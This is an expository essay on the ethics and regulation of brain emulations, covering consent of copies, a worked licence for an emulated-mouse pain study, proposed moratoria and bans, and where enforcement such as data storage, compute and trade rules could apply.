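Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of giving informed consent should not be made to work without it. For a human emulation in a study, this would mean waking each copy in comfort, explaining where it is and asking whether it wants to take part. They do not think consent is enough, because firms could engineer it or select for compliance. They would also avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A licence would therefore need a limit on pain that no volunteer could waive. Sandberg told Live Science that, under present views on self-experimentation, an emulation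 already could not volunteer for a lethal experiment and then be restored from a backup, but that views on acceptable suffering and risk have changed over time.

A laboratory could make consent meaningless by resetting a copy each time it refused and asking again. Suppose small random differences lead a copy to agree 5 per cent of the time. The laboratory would then have about a 95 per cent chance of getting a "yes" within 60 attempts, and it could save the copy that agreed and use it to start the whole study. To prevent this, a refusal should count for every copy started from the same saved state, unless the laboratory has changed the experiment substantially and an outside body allows it to ask again.

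Saved states could also improve consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could observe the effects of a mental modification and then approve or veto it. In a drug trial, one copy could take the drug and describe its effects to an untreated copy from the same file. The second copy would then know far better than any human volunteer how the drug would affect it. One copy would still have to go first, and it would be fairest to give it the lowest dose and the most generous arrangements for stopping.

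If a copy asks to stop, the laboratory can pause it at once, and it will feel nothing while people discuss what to do. The laboratory should then wake it without pain and let it choose between storage, continued life outside the study and deletion. Its choice should count only once the pain has gone, because a copy that asks for deletion while in agony may want only the pain to end. Before the study begins, the laboratory should set aside money to keep copies running, or it will have a reason to steer them towards deletion. It should also pause the other copies in the same condition and ask them, because they are nearly identical and probably feel the same.

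Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* includes a stricter list of rights for human-like emulations, which its writer first proposed in 2010. An emulation could refuse to be experimented on or shut down, and could choose whether to copy itself. The right over copying would have to cover the original file, or a laboratory could use that file to start new copies against a running copy's wishes.

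### A licence for a pain study on an emulated mouse

The Three Rs rule in animal research is to replace animals where possible, reduce their number and refine procedures to lessen suffering. Bostrom suggested in 2018 that a similar rule might guide research on some digital minds. An invented application to do research on emulations, modelled on British applications for animal research, shows how this could work.

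A company wants to test six possible drugs for nerve pain on an emulation of one mouse. It proposes four doses of each drug and an untreated group, making 25 groups of 1,000 copies. Each copy would spend two hours in pain, for a total of 50,000 hours across all copies. The company submits tests showing that morphine calms the emulation much as it calms a living mouse. These tests make it hard for the company to claim an exemption from Sandberg's principle, so the committee treats every copy as it would a living mouse.

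The company first considers replacement. It drops two of the drugs because tests on cultured cells show that they do not reach their target. According to the register, another laboratory has already run an untreated group from the same file and kept complete recordings. The company can use those recordings instead of running its own untreated group, which would have had no relief. Replacement works better here than with live animals, because scientists usually have to repeat the untreated groups in animal experiments.

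The animal rule's requirement to "reduce" the number of subjects fails for emulations. Researchers who use mice have their own reason to use fewer, because mice cost money to buy and house. Emulated runs are too cheap to have that effect, and larger groups always look more convincing, so only the licence keeps the number down. The committee needs a scientific argument for a limit, which statistics can provide.

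Suppose the effect of a drug varies between mice with variance *b*, and between runs of the same mouse with variance *w*. If the company uses *n* copies of one mouse to estimate the average effect in all mice, the variance of its estimate is *b* + *w*/*n*. If *b* and *w* both equal 1, the variance is 1.1 with ten copies and 1.001 with a thousand. The extra 990 copies reduce the standard error (the square root of the variance) by less than 5 per cent. With them, the company can measure the effect in one mouse very precisely, but it would have to map another brain to learn much more about mice in general, so the committee allows ten copies per group.

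To refine the procedure, the company simulates the nerve injury only once, under virtual anaesthetic, and starts every copy from the state saved afterwards. Each copy gets bedding, somewhere to hide and a way to move off the heated floor used to test its pain. Software pauses any copy whose pain-related brain activity exceeds the highest level recorded in living mice during approved experiments.

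| | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and doses | 6 drugs, 4 doses each | 4 drugs, 2 doses each |
| Untreated group | 1,000 copies | None; existing recordings |
| Copies per group | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total copies | 25,000 | 80 |
| Maximum time in pain per copy | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Maximum total time in pain | 50,000 hours | 40 hours |

The company begins with a pilot of one copy, which counts towards the 80. It then runs the groups a few copies at a time, which adds little delay because a new copy can start in moments. In one high-dose group, the software pauses the first three copies because the drug makes the pain worse, and the company abandons the group without starting the other seven. In total, the study uses 73 copies and involves less than 37 hours of pain.

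The company now has to decide what to do with the copies. Keeping all 73 running would take roughly 300 to 500 GPUs, possibly for two years, since a mouse can live that long. The committee allows the company to delete them while they are paused, as it would allow the painless killing of laboratory mice, but requires it to deposit the recordings so that nobody repeats the study. The committee also publishes a summary of the pain caused, including in the failed group.

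A comparable experiment on live mice would use about 80 animals and might leave each with an injured nerve for weeks. So even if the copies feel everything a mouse does, the emulated study does much less harm, and a committee that would have approved the live experiment has little reason to refuse this one. However, the results come from one mouse, so the company would still have to test a drug on other animals or on emulations of other brains before giving it to people.

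### Who would decide

Animal-research committees are the obvious choice to review experiments on emulated mice. Their members know how mice show pain and are used to asking whether an experiment needs so many subjects. They would need someone who could read the model's code, and in Britain Parliament would also have to extend the law. Human-research committees understand consent and withdrawal, but they seldom have to consider whether a volunteer should be created in the first place.

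A single national body, like the one that licenses embryo research in Britain, could develop expertise in both. It would also keep laboratories from choosing a friendly committee. But it would have almost nothing to do for years, and Chomanski gives good reasons to fear that the few companies it regulated would end up controlling it. It may be best to have the existing animal regulator oversee emulated animals, and to create a new body before anyone makes a human emulation. Birch's citizens' panels could set the limits on pain for both kinds of emulation, and specialists could apply those limits to individual studies.

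In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation. They wanted the largest AI organisations to appoint someone, perhaps part-time at first, to represent the interests of digital minds. More independent oversight would come later, and eventually regulation. They also warned that a conscientious developer acting alone might adopt rules so strict that it fell behind its competitors. An internal representative would be useful, but would depend on a salary from the company whose study they might want to stop.

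Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue, much as Leenaert does, for acting before anyone depends on the subjects. A company that had built its drug programme around 25,000 copies per study would fight a limit of 80, but no company would have to change its plans to accept that limit today.

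## Proposals to ban such research, and where any rule could be enforced

A licence for 80 copies still lets a laboratory create 80 minds that may suffer. Some philosophers think nobody should create such minds at all, at least until scientists understand suffering better. In the best-known proposal, *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness".

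### A moratorium until 2050

Metzinger assumes that all beings that can suffer, and only those, have moral standing, and that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. He argues that nobody should risk adding to suffering without very good reasons. Artificial suffering could increase the total dramatically and irreversibly, because conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans. Nobody can calculate this risk, since there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large, incalculable risk, so he wants the research to stop.

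The choice of 2050 doesn't follow from this argument, and Metzinger would let the ban end earlier or later depending on what scientists learn. He pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on what suffering is, but admits that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering or teach malicious people how to cause it.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says that Metzinger's argument for a moratorium is unsound as formulated and that he makes a category error. It describes him as arguing that conscious machines would cause human-like suffering on a global scale, but he claims only that they might, and that nobody can work out the odds. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that the risk is negligible, which is hard while philosophers still disagree about functionalism.

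Metzinger also lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it wants to end, and experience those states as real, without recognising them as representations. Blocking any one of the four would prevent suffering. The designer of a new AI system might manage that, although *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether anything could regulate behaviour as pain does without causing suffering. The developer of an emulation has much less freedom, because a faithful copy of a mouse would meet every condition that the mouse meets. A commenter on *The problem of artificial suffering*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that critically summarises Metzinger's paper, argued similarly that an emulated mind should resemble the original person, so it would be difficult to alter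 the code to make extreme suffering impossible.

The ban's weakest part is its wording, which covers research that "knowingly" risks consciousness. A company would break the rule if it admitted that its emulation might feel something, but not if it sincerely denied this. Eon might have broken the rule, because it said it took its fly's possible experience seriously, while most of the hobbyists would not have. *The problem of artificial suffering* criticises Metzinger for never listing which kinds of research he would ban, and predicts overwhelming financial and political resistance from the leading laboratories.

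A workable ban would specify what nobody may build, such as a running model of a whole vertebrate brain above a stated level of detail. Inspectors could check for such a model without a theory of consciousness. Asking courts whether a system is conscious would not help. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that legislation cannot settle an active scientific debate about AI consciousness.

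### Avoiding unclear cases

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give narrower advice, against creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human. The reason is a dilemma Schwitzgebel describes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). Suppose a system that is probably not a person costs its owner $10 a month to run. If the owner deletes it and it was a person after all, he has killed someone to save $10 a month. If society gives such systems full rights, humans may have to sacrifice real interests for machines that feel nothing, and even a safety test might violate a machine's rights. Schwitzgebel thinks that if relatively liberal theories of consciousness are right, the first AI persons will most likely be "treated as disposable property". Futurism quotes two theorists who would therefore build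 only systems "we know aren't significantly sentient".

This advice is easiest to follow when a developer can choose between building an obvious tool and building an obvious person. Developers of human emulations don't have that choice, because fidelity improves by degrees and the first emulations would probably also be damaged. They would have to spend years making emulations that are not clearly tools or persons before they could make a faithful copy, so the advice amounts to a ban on human emulation.

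The argument is much less persuasive for mice. The dilemma is terrible because granting full human rights by mistake would require such large sacrifices. Sandberg proposes giving an emulated mouse the same treatment the law requires for a real one, which would take some computing time and a lot of paperwork. If the emulated mouse turned out not to be sentient, the laboratory would have wasted money, but nobody would have given up anything comparable to a human right.

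### Building systems that are unlikely to be conscious

*The Rights Monster*, a working paper by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026), opposes personhood for AI altogether. Hoel runs the research non-profit Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They argue that an entity deserves human-like rights only if it has a unified, lasting consciousness that includes strong good and bad feelings. They think present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for such rights, partly because they operate in swarms.

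The paper's abstract and section headings do not mention brain emulations, and its case against AI consciousness concerns the design of artificial neural networks. An emulated woman with one personality and a lifetime of memories would come much closer to the paper's standard than a chatbot does. A copy of her might still fail that standard because someone deletes it after an hour, but that would be a poor reason to refuse it protection.

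One of their arguments applies fully to human emulations. In a blog post on the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel points out that AIs can be cloned, so a right to vote would soon let them outvote humans. If every copy of an emulated person could vote, whoever held the file could win elections by making more copies. Hoel also expects AIs to use almost any right to obtain more. But a welfare law like those that protect dogs would give the copies no rights to use in this way.

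Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that giving AIs rights need not mean losing control of them. In their view, American law could allow a compulsory off-switch even for AIs with a right to continued existence, provided that the switch suspended them reversibly and stored their state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They describe a ban on development as "plan A" and their own work as "plan B".

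Hoel and Aguirre want developers to use "qualiaphobic" designs, which have as little potential for consciousness as possible. Hoel (2026) describes some methods in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. One is to make a system more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and has almost no inner workings for a theory of consciousness to apply to. Developers could also break up any unity that the system's experience could have, or design the system to fail the requirements of the leading theories. Hoel concedes that such designs may need more computing power, and that some consciousness might survive, in which case developers would be too confident that it hadn't.

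For a chatbot, this may be a real alternative to a ban. An emulation, however, is useful because it reproduces the brain's inner workings, and Hoel treats a system that shares most of those workings as close to a human in its potential for consciousness. If an engineer replaced the workings with a lookup table, the result would be a simulation, as the 2008 roadmap uses the term. It could repeat the mouse's known responses, but it could not show what a new drug does, because it would lack the parts the drug acts on.

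Hoel recommends such designs so that people can deny AI personhood and still be morally consistent. Idaho's and Utah's laws against AI personhood put no requirements on how developers build AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that since 2022 legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI personhood, declare AI nonconscious or do something related, and that four of the bills have passed.

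### What a ban would cost

Under a ban, patients would lose any medical knowledge that emulations might have produced before 2050. Metzinger's argument allows for "very good reasons", and a treatment for Alzheimer's disease looks like one, since the patients certainly suffer and nobody knows whether the copies would. However, a mouse emulation may not exist for many years, and a ban on running whole-brain emulations would still let scientists map brains, compare healthy and diseased wiring, and model single circuits.

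Under a ban, laboratories would also go on experimenting on live mice. Suppose, as in the earlier drug screen, that a real mouse has a 90 per cent chance of being sentient and an emulation has a 10 per cent chance. One painful hour for the mouse then counts as much as nine for copies, so a ban would reduce expected suffering only if laboratories would otherwise have run more than nine copy-hours for each mouse-hour they replaced. If the emulation's chance is 1 per cent, the threshold rises to ninety. Copies cost so little to run that laboratories could easily exceed nine hours, and perhaps ninety, but a licence could cap the hours below either figure and spare the mice too.

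If one country banned emulation, the work could move to another, perhaps one with no inspections. Anyone with an emulation's file could send it abroad in an afternoon. Brain mapping is harder to move, because it needs specialised equipment and teams that take years to train.

### Humans only, or all vertebrates

A ban on emulating humans would require giving up relatively little today. Nobody is close to doing it, most Americans tell pollsters they oppose mind uploading, and drug companies could still use emulated mice. The ban would prevent the worst cases, such as a copy of a woman who remembers her children and cannot leave. It would not protect emulated mice, and it would disappoint people who hope to survive as emulations.

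A ban on emulating any vertebrate would cover the mice, but it would give up most of the medical benefit. Oddly, it would also forbid emulating a zebrafish larva, which has only about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly, while permitting emulation of an octopus, which has around 500 million. Lawmakers could add octopuses, as Britain did in its rules for live animals, but they would still have to decide how much of a brain a model must include for the ban to apply. Otherwise a laboratory might leave out a small region and claim that its model was exempt.

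A ban on emulating humans is easier to justify, because it gives up much less.

### Where a rule could be enforced

A laboratory has to map a brain, obtain or share the map, write software, find computers and use the results. Each stage depends on something a regulator might control.

| Stage | What is scarce | Who controls it | Similar existing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Well-preserved brains, electron microscopes, proofreaders | Mapping laboratories, brain banks, funders | Licences for animal research and for storing human tissue |
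| Releasing the map | The file, until someone publishes it | The laboratory, its funders and journals | Controlled access to human genetic data |
| Running software | Knowledge of how to set the model's neurons | Modellers and code-hosting sites | American export controls on encryption in the 1990s |
| Computing power | Advanced chips, but only for large brains | Chipmakers and data centres | American export controls on AI chips |
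| Publication or sale | Official approval and access to buyers | Journals and drug regulators | The EU ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals |

Scanning a brain with twenty electron microscopes is hard to hide because it requires a building, a staff and a large grant, to which the funder can attach conditions. E11's barcodes would weaken this control by letting researchers use light microscopes, which are ordinary laboratory equipment. But neurons have to make the barcodes while they are alive, so the method would not work on a brain donated after death. A ban on scanning would also stop neuroscientists who only want to study wiring, so it makes more sense to allow scanning and restrict what can be done with the resulting file.

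Genetics offers a model for that. The US National Institutes of Health keeps some human genetic data in an archive where researchers must apply, state their purpose and promise not to pass the data on. Connectome researchers publish their data for everyone. They would have good reasons to resist similar limits, since other scientists need the data to check their work. Biologists faced a similar argument in 2011, when an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details from papers on how bird flu could spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself within months, and both papers appeared in full.

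Rules would be hardest to enforce on software. The basic rule for simulating a neuron takes only a few lines of code. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but programmers spread the code anyway, once as a printed book, and the government had given up most of the controls by 2000. The obstacle for modellers now is ignorance of the biology, which will shrink as scientists publish more.

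Controls on computing power would work for human emulations but hardly at all for emulated mice. Running Fudan University's human-sized model at natural speed would take about 1.7 million GPUs, assuming speed increases in proportion to the number of GPUs. An emulated mouse might need seven. With those seven, a laboratory could run a thousand copies for an hour each, one after another, in six weeks, and it would look like any other small customer of the data centre.

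Rules on what companies may sell can affect research done abroad. Since 2013 the EU has barred companies from relying on new animal tests to sell cosmetics there, even if they did the tests elsewhere. A drug regulator could likewise refuse results from unlicensed emulations. But it would not notice if a company used emulations to choose a compound and then submitted only cell and clinical data, unless companies had to declare how they chose compounds and faced penalties for lying.

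### How big a human wiring file would be

A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections. At four to eight bytes each, recording them would take a file of 0.4 to 8 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The assumed size per connection is reasonable, since the fly file in the Minecraft add-on uses 7.4 bytes per connection. The low end needs some compression, because four bytes are too few to give each of 86 billion neurons its own number.

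| Brain | File for one copy | Time to send at one gigabit a second | GPUs needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 46.6 megabytes | Under half a second | 1 |
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 2–4 hours | 4–7 |
| Human | 0.4–8 petabytes | 5 weeks to 2 years | 1,400–28,000 |

The human estimate covers only which neurons connect and perhaps how strongly. It leaves out the cells' shapes, their receptors and ion channels, the rules by which synapses change, hormones, and the brain's activity at any given moment. Storing ten more four-byte numbers for each connection would raise the total to between 4.4 and 48 petabytes. The estimate also leaves out the original images, which would take up more than a million petabytes, but running a copy wouldn't require them.

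The human file would be at least eight million times the size of the fly's, too large to spread as a casual download. But at its smallest it would fit on fourteen 30-terabyte disks, which one person could carry out of a building, so size alone would not keep it secret.

### Before and after release

A brain map is easiest to control before its release, when only a few organisations have it and each can refuse to share it. After release, every recipient can make more copies, and nobody can recall them all. The fly map got little use for most of a year and then was used in hundreds of projects within weeks, so a regulator that waited for signs of misuse would have acted too late.

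Secure storage could postpone that moment without ending the research. The file would stay in one facility, and approved scientists would send in programs and receive only the results. Two institutions could each hold half of the encryption key, so that neither could release the file alone. The facility's computers would log every run, and inspectors could check the logs against the licence and the electricity used. Staff who reported abuse would need legal protection, since insiders exposed most of the earlier scandals.

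If the file leaked, inspection could not stop a hobbyist with seven rented GPUs, but it would still be useful for policing drug companies and large data centres. These have premises, accounts and something to lose, and they are also the most likely to run millions of copies.

### What an international agreement would need

Countries would first have to agree on what to prohibit, which they failed to do for cloning. Almost every government opposed cloning a human baby, but some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. A treaty that covered only human emulation would have a better chance than one that also covered mouse emulation.

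Members would then need a way to check on one another. Inspectors visit declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, partly because small laboratories with legitimate uses are hard to monitor. Human emulation would be easier to inspect because it would need a large scanning centre and thousands of chips. Mouse emulation would be hard to monitor, like work in a small biology laboratory, so governments would do better to agree on secure storage for the brain maps and on refusing drug data from unlicensed work.

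The agreement could begin without every country. Few places can map a mammal's brain, and if their governments and main funders signed before the first map was finished, a laboratory elsewhere would have no file to run. Metzinger doubts that politicians will achieve anything like this. *The problem of artificial suffering* reports that his time on a European Commission expert group on AI convinced him that scientists would have to find a solution themselves. The few teams able to map a mouse brain could start by agreeing not to publish a complete map until secure storage exists.
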